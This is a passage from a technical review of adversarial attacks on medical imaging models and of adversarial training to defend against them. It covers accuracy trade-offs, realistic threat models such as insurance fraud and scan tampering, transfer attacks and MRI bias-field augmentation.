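Dong and colleagues also trained U-Nets to outline skin lesions and lungs, and adversarial training only slightly lowered their accuracy on unaltered images. For skin lesions, the Dice score on these images fell from 0.883 to 0.867. Under a PGD attack at 8/255 that directly targeted the Dice score, the ordinary model scored 0.140 and the adversarially trained one scored 0.694. For lungs on chest X-rays, adversarial training lowered the clean score from 0.988 to 0.981 and raised the score under attack from 0.246 to 0.860.

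The models can't have reached these scores by giving the same answer for every pixel. Marking the entire image as lesion would score 0.867 only if lesions filled about three quarters of a typical image. Marking the entire X-ray as lung would score 0.981 only if the lungs filled 96% of it.

Adversarial training most likely reduces outlining accuracy so little because the edge of a lung is long and has strong contrast, so a change of 8 brightness levels does little to hide it, whereas early retinopathy may show only as a few tiny red dots. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, outlining relies more on robust features, which adversarial training leaves in place. Outlining also provides a label for every pixel, while diagnosis provides only one per image. The scoring matters too, because a slight shift in an outline lowers its Dice score only a little, but a flipped diagnosis is counted as wrong.

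Dong and colleagues tested the outlining models with PGD but not with AutoAttack, so their scores under attack may be somewhat too high. Adversarial training also slowed these models more than it slowed the retinopathy classifier. Each pass through the skin images took 148.5 seconds instead of 13.8, almost eleven times as long, while PGD training of the classifier took just over three times as long as ordinary training.

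### How common attacks must be for the trade to pay

Whether a loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the clean accuracy after ordinary and adversarial training, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the corresponding accuracies under attack. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of all images, the two models make equally many errors when

$$q = \frac{C_0 - C_1}{(C_0 - C_1) + (R_1 - R_0)} .$$

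For PGD training on the two-class retinopathy task, $q = 12.5 / (12.5 + 42.1)$, or about 23%. Adversarial training would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than that share of all photographs, which is hard to imagine in any clinic. The same calculation with Dice scores gives about 3% for skin lesions and 1% for lungs.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which favours the ordinary model. An attacker can choose the patient and the moment, and someone committing insurance fraud gains from every altered image. Lower accuracy on clean images, however, affects patients every day, whether or not anyone ever attacks the model. Dong and colleagues describe this as an ethical dilemma and do not resolve it.

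### Smaller budgets

A smaller perturbation budget is easier to defend against. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, tested cancer classifiers for CT, mammography and MRI with a budget of 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about half a brightness level out of 255, or a sixteenth of the budget in the retinopathy benchmark.

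They used VGG16, an older 16-layer network, on 2,600 lung nodules, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions. Half of each training batch was clean and half had been attacked with seven steps of PGD. They balanced the two classes, so always predicting the same class gives about 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Scan | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Ordinary training, PGD | Adversarial training, PGD |
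|---|---|---|---|
| CT, lung | 75.4 | 26.9 | 67.7 |
| Mammography | 76.4 | 27.7 | 63.4 |
| MRI, brain | 93.6 | 24.3 | 87.2 |

Under attack, all three adversarially trained models did better than always giving the same answer, and the MRI model came within about 6 points of the ordinary model's clean accuracy. Joel and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after adversarial training, so their experiment measures the gain in robustness but not the effect on clean accuracy.

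The benefit shrank as the test attacks grew stronger. The models gained little robustness if the training budget was too small, and if it was too large, they stopped learning and did badly on both clean and attacked images. In work by Hirano and colleagues, adversarial training generally failed to make classifiers of skin images, retinal cross-sections and chest X-rays more robust. Joel and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that such differences come from the training procedure, for example from using one attack step instead of several.

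A later review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance and often lowers its accuracy. Its figures for undefended CT, mammography and MRI models match those of Joel and colleagues at a budget of 0.004, so they are not independent confirmation.

Dong and colleagues varied the perturbation budget used in adversarial training on 10,000 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. On clean images, the ordinary model had an AUC of 71.0%, where 50% is chance. A model trained with a budget of 8/255 scored 71.4%, and one trained with 4/255 scored 73.6%, so adversarial training did not lower AUC on clean images here and may have raised it. They suggest that small perturbations work as extra training data because chest X-rays all have much the same layout.

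Those two models were also almost equally robust. Under PGD at 1/255 they scored 67.1% and 65.9%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary model. At 4/255 both were close to chance, at 53.1% and 51.7%, and at 8/255 both were well below it. For X-rays like these, the larger training budget gave very little protection against attacks of the strength it was meant to resist.

Joel and colleagues found another use for small budgets, one that requires no retraining. For each test image, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed the ordinary model's prediction, then removed the 20% of images that needed the least perturbation. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT, from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammography and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. These figures imply that the CT model was right on only about 52% of the removed images. Joel and colleagues propose sending such images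 to a radiologist. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but the model would remain as easy to attack as before.

### More data and separate normalisation

Han and colleagues compared three versions of each model: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and a single set of batch normalisation layers, and one with adversarial training and two sets. They used 917 knee MRI scans, 888 chest CT scans and 191,027 chest X-rays.

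With a single set of layers, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the two small collections, and the gap was smaller on the X-rays. With two sets, AUC, sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly from ordinary training on any of the three collections. On 22,433 X-rays from a different institution, the X-ray model with two sets again came close to the ordinary model and did better than the model with one.

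The external test is the most convincing part of this evidence, because models often lose accuracy at a new hospital and the adversarially trained model did not lose noticeably more than the ordinary one. The evidence that data size affects the loss of accuracy is weaker, because the three collections also differ in body part, type of scan and diagnostic question, any of which could change the result. Training on 1%, 10% and 100% of the same X-rays would isolate the effect of size. On the small collections, where the difference was not significant, the statistical test may also have missed a modest loss.

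The size of the allowed changes matters here too, since Han and colleagues' limit of 1.3 brightness levels is far below the 8 in the retinopathy benchmark. The high accuracy on clean images also comes from the network's path for clean images, which may not be the robust path.

Han and colleagues also looked for a benefit that doesn't depend on attackers. They produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Six radiologists rated how well the maps for 100 images from each collection pointed to the disease, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). On X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model, 2.20 after adversarial training with one set of layers and 2.69 with two. In the same order, the averages were 0.49, 0.74 and 2.17 on knee MRI, and 0.47, 2.32 and 2.50 on CT.

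The ordinary maps were close to useless, so this is a large improvement, although even the best average is only about halfway up the scale. The improvement fits the idea that adversarial training removes fragile features and leaves ones a person can recognise. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that adversarial training concentrated their larger models' saliency maps on the relevant anatomy. Neither result shows that radiologists make better diagnoses with the maps.

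### The choice of network

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy far more in one network than in another. Rodriguez and colleagues trained ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers against PGD attacks. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points on chest X-rays, 5 to 7 on skin images and 7 to 32 on retinal cross-sections. The attack budgets differed between tasks, so only comparisons within a task are fair. The retinal losses are also less certain because each ResNet has the same published average for skin and retinal images before adversarial training, and one set may be a copying error.

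The best network size depended on the task. On chest X-rays, the 8-layer network scored 94.0% on clean images and 82.1% under attack, compared with 89.9% and 61.1% for the 50-layer network. On retinal cross-sections, the 50-layer network did better, scoring 88.7% and 68.0% compared with 78.1% and 47.3% for the 8-layer network. Mądry and colleagues' rule that adversarial training needs a large network therefore holds for the retinal images but not for the chest X-rays. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest choosing the network with the best clean accuracy after adversarial training, since it will probably also be the most robust. If clean accuracy is about equal, they suggest the simplest network.

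The network can also change which training method looks best. In Dong and colleagues' four-grade retinopathy test at 8/255, HAT was the least robust method on ResNet-18, with 1.7% under AutoAttack, and the most robust on Wide-ResNet-28-10, with 43.9%. A gap that large suggests that HAT's settings suited one network and not the other, so it is a poor basis for ranking the methods.

The downsides of adversarial training varied most in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025). They trained five networks on 3,297 images to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 in training and 4/255 in the attacks. The last column of the table gives accuracy under a self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

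| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | FGSM, adversarial training | Self-tuning PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 82.7 | 27.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 80.8 | 7.4 |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, lost about 5 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 61 points of accuracy under attack. Neethunath and colleagues credit ConvNeXt's design for this result, and blame the failure of MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 on depth-wise convolutions, which save computation by filtering each channel separately. But ConvNeXt also uses depth-wise convolutions, so they can't be the whole explanation.

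The experiment seems to have other problems. Three of the networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which means the attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged. ResNet-50's AUC on clean images was 0.45, worse than chance. EfficientNet-B2's clean accuracy was below the 54.6% that a model would get on the full collection by labeling every lesion benign.

Batch normalisation may be responsible. If these networks trained only on attacked images, their running averages would fit clean images poorly. All four weaker networks normally use batch normalisation, whereas ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, which works on each image separately and keeps no running averages. The comparison may therefore reflect differences in normalisation more than in architecture. Neethunath and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. The 42-point loss for EfficientNet-B2 looks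 more like failed training than a normal trade-off for robustness.

### Vision transformers and foundation models

A different network architecture might give some robustness without adversarial training. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. On tissue slides, the transformers were about as accurate as the convolutional networks and far harder to attack. Adversarial training and dual batch normalisation helped the convolutional networks, but only if the developer knew what type of attack to expect.

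Attackers have since adapted to transformers. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) describes how the mechanism that links distant patches can help an attacker. Most pathology foundation models use vision transformers. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once, in pathology often on millions of slides, and then reuse for many tasks, so a weakness in one could affect every diagnostic tool built on it.

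There is little evidence on adversarial training for medical foundation models. Dong and colleagues started with a version of CLIP (a model that matches images to text) pretrained on radiology data. They fine-tuned it with three adversarial methods on one collection of chest X-rays and reports, then tested it on three others without further training. The best method, FARE, had an AUC of 0.866 on clean images and 0.694 under PGD attack on CheXpert, 0.702 and 0.541 on ChestX-ray14, and 0.627 and 0.505 on PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, many of them rare.

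Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the robustness carries over well to new collections is fair for CheXpert, but the PadChest result under attack is almost exactly chance. They give no scores for the same model without adversarial fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fine-tuning increased robustness or reduced clean accuracy.

### How hard the test attack was

Testing only with a weak attack such as FGSM can make a model look more robust than it is. For the ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained with HAT on four retinopathy grades, accuracy at 8/255 was 13.3% under FGSM, 11.3% under PGD and 1.7% under AutoAttack. The gap was larger for Neethunath and colleagues' MobileNetV2, which scored 66.4% under FGSM, 19.9% under PGD and 0.2% under the self-tuning version of PGD.

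One of the most favourable recent results comes from *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026). Balli, Stendardo and colleagues studied a neural network that stands in for human readers when physicists choose CT settings. The network looks for faint objects in test scans to help physicists find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. The 30,000 images showed a plastic phantom, and some included a cylinder 3 to 7 mm wide. The network rated its confidence that an object was present on a four-point scale and marked the object's position.

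The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, changed the confidence rating in 52% of cases before adversarial training and 7% afterwards. The figure was 13% when the training also included attacks on the marked position. The network's ability to detect and locate objects did not change significantly and stayed close to that of human readers. Training against attacks on the confidence rating also made the marked position harder to attack, presumably because both outputs rely on the same internal features.

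Balli and colleagues first tried retraining a model on stored adversarial examples, repeating the cycle with new examples made against each retrained version. They saw no gain in robustness, which supports the case for generating fresh attacks throughout training.

The fall from 52% to 7% is harder to interpret. A Carlini–Wagner attack normally defeats an undefended network almost every time, and in Dong and colleagues' benchmark it reduced the ordinary retinopathy model's accuracy to 0% at 8/255. Here it failed on nearly half the images even without a defence. The network produces a single continuous confidence score, which Balli and colleagues had to convert into four artificial class scores to run the attack, and this conversion may have weakened the attack. A stronger attack might succeed against the retrained network far more than 7% of the time.

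Their single-step attack almost never succeeded against the retrained network at budgets up to about 0.01, but its success rate reached about 60% at a budget of 0.1. They did not test with PGD or AutoAttack. A phantom is also much simpler than a patient, with a plain background and at most one object to find, so retraining may reduce performance on clinical scans even though it caused no measurable loss in performance on phantoms.

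## What makes an adversarial example realistic in a clinic?

Most tests of medical image models let the attacker change every pixel independently by a few brightness levels. This assumes that someone can edit the image between the scanner and the model. It also leaves out changes that happen every day, such as a patient turning slightly or a technician choosing a different exposure. An adversarial example is realistic if it passes four tests:

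1. Someone or something can alter the input at that point. A person might edit a stored file or tilt a camera, and a loose electrode can distort a signal with no attacker involved.
2. The altered input obeys the physics, the physiology and the recording rules. In a patient record, for example, the body mass index has to match the height and weight.
3. The correct answer is unchanged, so a competent clinician reading the altered input would reach the same diagnosis.
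4. The altered input gets past the checks that staff and software apply.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues give a similar list for text, network traffic and malware, which they credit to Pierazzi and colleagues. They also require the change to survive preprocessing, the automatic steps that prepare an input for the model. In a hospital, resizing or compressing an image could remove faint noise.

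An attack can pass some of these tests and fail others. Finlayson and colleagues made a visible patch that works on any image, and suggested that an eye doctor could attach one to a camera lens without touching the computer system. The patch cut accuracy to 0.3% on retinal photographs, 0% on chest X-rays and 0% on skin images, while patches cut from ordinary medical images left accuracy at 78.5%, 92.1% and 67.5%, respectively. An attacker can easily reach the lens, but anyone who looks at the photograph will see the patch, and if it covers the lesion, the correct answer may change too.

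### Searching over transformations

To search for realistic examples, a developer replaces free pixel noise with a transformation $T_t$, whose settings $t$ control what happens to the input:

$$\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; L\big(f_\theta(T_t(x)),\, y\big).$$

The feasible set $\mathcal{T}$ contains every setting that the developer considers possible. The settings could control a smooth brightness drift across an MRI scan, a slow wander in an ECG's baseline, or an error in a glucose reading. Pixel noise is the special case $T_\delta(x) = x + \delta$, where no value of $\delta$ exceeds the budget. In adversarial training, a search over $\mathcal{T}$ replaces the inner maximisation.

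Some of these searches have so few options that they don't require a gradient. If $t$ is a camera angle between −10 and 10 degrees, a developer can try all 201 angles in steps of a tenth of a degree and keep the worst.

The pixel budget also excludes some changes that a person would barely notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is subtle to the eye but usually large by any of the standard measures. At a sharp edge between bone and lung, the shift could change a pixel's value from 200 to 40, a difference of 160 levels, which is 20 times a budget of 8.

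For tables of measurements, it is often easier to write down the rules that a realistic example must satisfy. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe network data in which the number of bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. None of the examples from ordinary PGD satisfied the rules for this data, while all of those from an attack designed around the rules did. An input that satisfies the known rules may still be impossible, because the list of rules may be incomplete.

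Realistic adversarial examples take more time and expertise to make than unrealistic ones. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments, realistic attacks took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per example. The slowest realistic attack took 45 seconds per malware file, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD, an unrealistic attack. Someone who knows the field usually also has to write the rules that define a realistic example.

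### Who has a motive, and who has access

The best-documented motive is money. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how US insurers use machine learning to screen claims and how clinics adjust their claims to get them approved. Many clinics upcode, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

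That advice nearly passes all four tests. The clinic writes the codes, the combination is valid, the patient's condition doesn't change, and a reviewer would find nothing false. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) argues that such behaviour could already count as an adversarial attack, though a technically boring one.

Altering images would become profitable if insurers used image models to approve payments. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier labels it malignant. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect fraudsters to start by sending photographs of other patients' moles. Software could catch a swapped image, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. If the insurer checks for swaps, the next step is to add faint noise to the right patient's photograph, which leaves the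 identifying details in place.

According to Finlayson's FAQ, milder manipulation is more likely. Doctors who would never send a fake image might be comfortable rotating a real one or picking the most favourable of several photographs. Picking among photographs can be effective. If a classifier wrongly calls a benign mole malignant in 10% of photographs, and the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that it will misclassify at least one of ten. Photographs of the same mole look alike, so the errors would not be fully independent and the real figure would be lower.

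Doctors, drug companies and insurers could also have reasons to alter the data an algorithm receives. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor adding particular phrases to a record so that an algorithm approves an opioid for a patient in severe pain. They also imagine a drug company adding noise to scans taken after treatment. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical insurer that adds noise to mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery.

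Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, sort possible attackers by motive and access:

| Attacker | Possible motive | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgical waiting list | Data that the patient supplies, for example in telemedicine |
| Clinician or other care staff | Bill for unnecessary or fictitious treatment | Can choose inputs and see the model's answers |
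| Company hosting the model | Learn private information | Training data and sometimes the model itself |
| Insurer or other outside organisation | Influence predictions that affect its income | Little, so it would probably need a partner |
| Cybercriminal | Collect a ransom, steal records or disrupt care | Weaknesses in image archives and old operating systems, or phishing |

The clinicians and insurers in this table have the clearest financial reasons to fool a model, but they usually don't have its weights. The hosting company may have them, but it has less reason to cause wrong diagnoses. A white-box test therefore assumes a more capable attacker than most clinics are likely to face, unless the weights are public or someone steals them.

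Research covers these possibilities unevenly. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed dealt with evasion by adversarial examples, 41.1% with diagnosis from images, and only 2% with predicting a patient's risk of disease.

### Easier ways to do harm

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would choose subtle perturbations. To make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, an attacker could calculate a pattern of stickers that fools the car's software, or knock the sign over. Knocking it over works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

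Attackers have similar shortcuts in hospitals. An intruder who can edit scans can probably also delete them, lock them or attach them to the wrong patient. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* describes a case presented at a 2026 radiology congress in which one phishing email forced a county's health service to go back to pen and paper for months. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that radiology departments are particularly vulnerable to ordinary cyberattacks. Finlayson also thought attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely, because people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few seemed motivated to do it.

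This argument works well for sabotage and extortion, because a blackmailer wants the hospital to notice. It works less well for fraud, since a clinic that plans to overbill for years needs every claim to look normal. But a fraudster would probably start with the billing codes, and would not need to alter an image until an insurer used a model to check it. In March 2019, Finlayson found no insurer or regulator using image models for approvals.

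### Reported attacks outside research

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare, although cruder manipulation was extremely common. As of late 2026, there still seems to be no well-documented case.

Recent warnings describe hypothetical attacks. In a 2026 talk reported by MedicalExpo e-Magazine, Renato Cuocolo described a possible future form of ransomware in which attackers would insert a few false images into a hospital's archive and demand payment to reveal which images were genuine. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in January 2026, uses an invented hospital insider to illustrate its warning about corrupted training data.

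There is one claim of a real attack, in AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*. The post describes invisible changes to several hundred chest X-rays at an NHS trust in England, which the trust supposedly confirmed in May 2026. It is anonymous, names neither the trust nor the software supplier, and appears to be uncorroborated, so it is not good evidence that the attack happened.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary model error. A hospital would struggle to tell the two apart without a trusted copy of the original image.

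### Tampering that changes the disease in the scan

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) intercepted and changed CT scans in an active hospital network during a covert penetration test, a simulated attack used to find security weaknesses. They also used a GAN to add or remove signs of lung cancer, and the altered scans fooled three radiologists and a screening model. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), the radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience, and the model misdiagnosed every patient with a tampered scan in the blind trial.

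These scans don't meet the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. The patient's health hasn't changed, but the scan now shows something different. A radiologist or model that reports an inserted tumour has read the scan correctly.

Adversarial training is the wrong defence against convincing inserted tumours. If a developer labelled scans containing them as healthy, the model would learn to ignore real tumours that look the same. A better defence is to check whether the file has changed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest that the scanner compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data, as soon as it captures an image. The hospital can compute the hash again before the model reads the image and compare the two.

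The same check would catch faint noise added to a stored file, and it requires no retraining. It would miss a patch on the lens or a carefully chosen camera angle, because those affect the image before the scanner computes the hash. Realistic adversarial training may therefore be most useful for changes that happen before or during recording.

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) argue that faint noise is a more likely attack than fake disease, because convincing fake disease is hard to produce and small noise is guaranteed to look realistic. Mirsky and colleagues' results weaken the first claim, since their method altered scans in milliseconds and fooled specialists. The second claim also has limits, since at a noise budget of 0.02 Bortsova and colleagues could see subtle changes in radiology images, though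 the noise was almost invisible in eye and pathology images.

Human reviewers may not catch the more elaborate fakes. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five radiologists to tell real mammograms from fake ones. The law firm Reed Smith reports that their accuracy ranged from 29% to 71%. Guessing would give about 50% if real and fake images were equally common.

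### How well attacks transfer from a substitute model

Bortsova and colleagues regard transfer attacks as the most realistic threat to medical image systems, and they tested how closely the substitute model must resemble the target. They used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and started each with either random weights or weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

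In one experiment, each target was trained on a small dataset and each substitute on a larger one that shared no images with it. The table gives the target's AUC (0.5 is chance), averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks.

| Starting weights of both models | Attack | Eye images | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | None | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pre-trained | Substitute with the same design | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
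| Pre-trained | Substitute with a different design | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random | None | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random | Substitute with the same design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random | Substitute with a different design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Pre-training made the eye model much more accurate and much easier to attack. The attack was weaker when the substitute model had a different design, but the eye model's AUC still fell below chance. The attack had almost no effect on the models that started from random weights, though this means little for the eye model, which was only slightly better than chance before the attack. Random weights gave less protection when the target model had more training data, and some attacks then reduced performance by up to 35%.

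The eye and pathology results differ too much for a single transfer rate to describe medical AI. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transferred best where pre-training had improved accuracy most. Attacks were considerably weaker when the attacker's model and the target model had different training data, and weaker still when their designs also differed.

They advise developers not to rely only on public datasets and standard pre-trained networks, and to keep design details private, though they accept that this might reduce accuracy. Secrecy also conflicts with peer review and regulatory scrutiny, and it does little against an attacker who can query the model thousands of times. Using private training data is probably the easiest part of the advice to follow, since many hospitals and manufacturers already have data they can't publish.

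In the more recent *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report much higher transfer rates. They tested seven networks on four medical image datasets, with seven attacks and five budgets. They report that attacks succeeded 91% to 93% of the time when transferred between vision transformers and 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks. They didn't test transfer between the two families.

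These figures probably don't measure transfer very well. Curl and colleagues used networks pre-trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning them on the medical tasks, and counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success. A model that guesses among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time even without an attack. The reported success rate also hardly changed as the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, staying between 75.5% and 79.0% for transfers between convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is largely unrelated to the size of the perturbation, but a simpler explanation is that many of the answers were already wrong before the attack. Counting only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack would show which explanation is right.

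### The dispute over worst-case noise

Pixel noise remains the standard test partly because it is strict and easy to measure. Two laboratories can compare results using the same attack and perturbation budget, without first agreeing on how patients move or how a scanner fails. If the budget is small enough, the noise almost certainly doesn't change the correct diagnosis. A model that withstands every perturbation within the budget also withstands any accidental change within it, however unlikely.

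Finlayson's FAQ also argues that adversarial examples are a reason for concern in any safety-critical system, even if nobody ever attacks it. They show that the model hasn't learned which changes should make no difference to its answer.

Gilmer and colleagues question the value of the test for security. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker's changes had to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Attackers may prefer subtle changes, but they can usually make obvious ones or start from a different input. The insurance case is perhaps the best medical candidate, because the photograph has to show the right patient and pass an audit, but even there the attacker might only need to change the angle of the photograph.

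Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues note that adversarial noise has almost no chance of occurring by accident. If nobody can edit the files either, the model will never receive such noise, and the extra mistakes that adversarial training causes on ordinary images are harder to justify.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that whether training on unrealistic examples also protects against realistic ones depends on the field. For text, they compared training on scrambled spellings with training on synonyms. A classifier of film reviews scored 5.5% under a synonym attack after ordinary training, 9.3% after training on misspellings and 17.7% after training on synonyms. For offensive tweets, the scores were 11.6%, 19.2% and 43.2%. Generating four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap. A spelling checker also filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks, compared with 7.3%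 of the synonym attacks.

On one network traffic dataset, training on unrealistic examples generated with PGD raised a detector's accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100%, the same improvement as training on realistic examples. However, training on unrealistic examples failed to protect the malware model.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions in which attacks move an input. In network traffic, PGD and the realistic attack pushed inputs in nearly the same direction, but in malware the directions differed. Misspellings and synonyms also pushed text in similar directions, but the misspelled examples covered a smaller part of the model's internal space. None of these experiments used medical data, but they suggest a simple check for medical developers, who could make a few realistic examples and see whether noise moves the model's internal signals in the same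 way. If it doesn't, more noise training probably won't help.

### When the feasible set is too narrow

A developer who insists on realism can also err by leaving out changes that do occur. Suppose the feasible set for chest X-rays allows rotations of up to 5 degrees, and the model gives the right answer at every angle in that range. A portable X-ray of a patient who can't sit up might be rotated 12 degrees, and the model could fail on it despite perfect robust accuracy over that range.

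Mistakenly excluding difficult cases from the feasible set raises robust accuracy or leaves it unchanged, without improving the model. This is because the worst loss over a set cannot exceed the worst loss over a larger set that contains it. Robust accuracy therefore means little without a description of the feasible set and a reason for each limit.

Testing image changes one at a time can easily miss failures caused by combinations. A model may handle slight rotation, low exposure and heavy compression separately but fail when all three occur together. If each has 20 possible settings, testing them one at a time takes 60 trials, while testing every combination takes 8,000.

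Attackers make omissions more serious because they can look for whatever the developer left out. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish defending against an existing attack from defending against a later one. The developer can collect examples and retrain on them if the attack method is fixed, but has to anticipate every change the attacker might try if the attacker can study the finished model. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues warn that acting too early could lock medicine into inaccurate threat models, and a regulator that fixed one list of allowed changes would run that risk.

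Pixel noise can help expose such gaps because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is plausible. If a model passes every realistic test but fails under very faint noise, the developer has a reason to look for a natural change with the same effect. Errors from clinical use are more direct evidence. An X-ray that the model misread because of an unusual position belongs in the feasible set, even if nobody had thought of that position.

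## How are realistic adversarial scans made and used in training?

Physicists already have formulas for common MRI faults, so developers can make realistic adversarial scans by searching over the formulas' settings. Developers use generative networks to draw lung nodules and breast tumours, which are too irregular for a short formula.

### A bias field in MRI

The magnetic field in an MRI scanner is never perfectly even, so the same tissue can look brighter on one side of an image than on the other. Specialists call this smooth variation a bias field. Software can reduce it but can't easily remove all of it. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, used bias fields to train a network that outlines the muscle of the heart's left ventricle. Their altered image is

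$$x_{\text{bias}} = x \odot \Phi(c), \qquad |\Phi(c) - 1| \le 0.3 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by the value of the field $\Phi$ at that position. The search controls only $c$, a 4 × 4 grid of control points spread evenly over the image. Software fits a smooth surface to the 16 values and takes its exponential, which keeps the field positive. If all 16 values are zero, the field equals 1 everywhere and the image stays the same.

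The limit of 0.3 allows a pixel with a brightness of 100 to change to anything from 70 to 130. This is a much larger change than the usual pixel budget allows, but neighbouring pixels change by almost the same factor. Suppose the heart muscle has a brightness of 100 and the blood next to it 150. If the field there is 0.8, they become 80 and 120, so the blood is still 1.5 times as bright and the boundary is still visible. The search also adjusts only 16 numbers, rather than the 16,384 pixels in a 128 × 128 image, so it can't produce fine noise.

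Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the unaltered image through the network and keep the predicted outline.
2. Give the control points random values, apply the field and predict the outline again.
3. Compute how the disagreement between the two predictions depends on each control point, and move the points in the direction that increases it.
4. Rescale the field if it exceeds the 30% limit.
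5. Adjust the network's weights so that the two predictions agree and, if the image has a label, so that the first prediction matches it.

This search is PGD applied to control points instead of pixels. Chen and colleagues found that one step was enough. They measured disagreement with the KL divergence plus a term that compares the edges of the two outlines. Like the second term of TRADES, this measure needs no label, so the search also works on scans that no expert has outlined. They adapted this idea from virtual adversarial training (VAT), an earlier method that uses pixel noise.

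The test used a public collection of heart scans from 100 people, 20 of them healthy and 20 with each of four heart conditions. With labelled scans from only one person, training with ordinary random changes such as rotation and stretching gave a mean Dice score of 0.560. Adding virtual adversarial training (VAT) raised it to 0.570, and adding adversarial bias fields instead raised it to 0.650. With labelled scans from three people, the scores were 0.796, 0.811 and 0.826, in the same order.

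A second experiment helps separate the effect of the search from the effect of realism. The network learned only from healthy hearts, and the test set had 80 people with heart disease and 4 healthy people. The last three rows of the table use the same measure of disagreement.

| Changes used in training | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random changes | 0.841 |
| The same, plus random bias fields | 0.852 |
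| The same, plus adversarial pixel noise | 0.856 |
| The same, plus adversarial bias fields | 0.868 |

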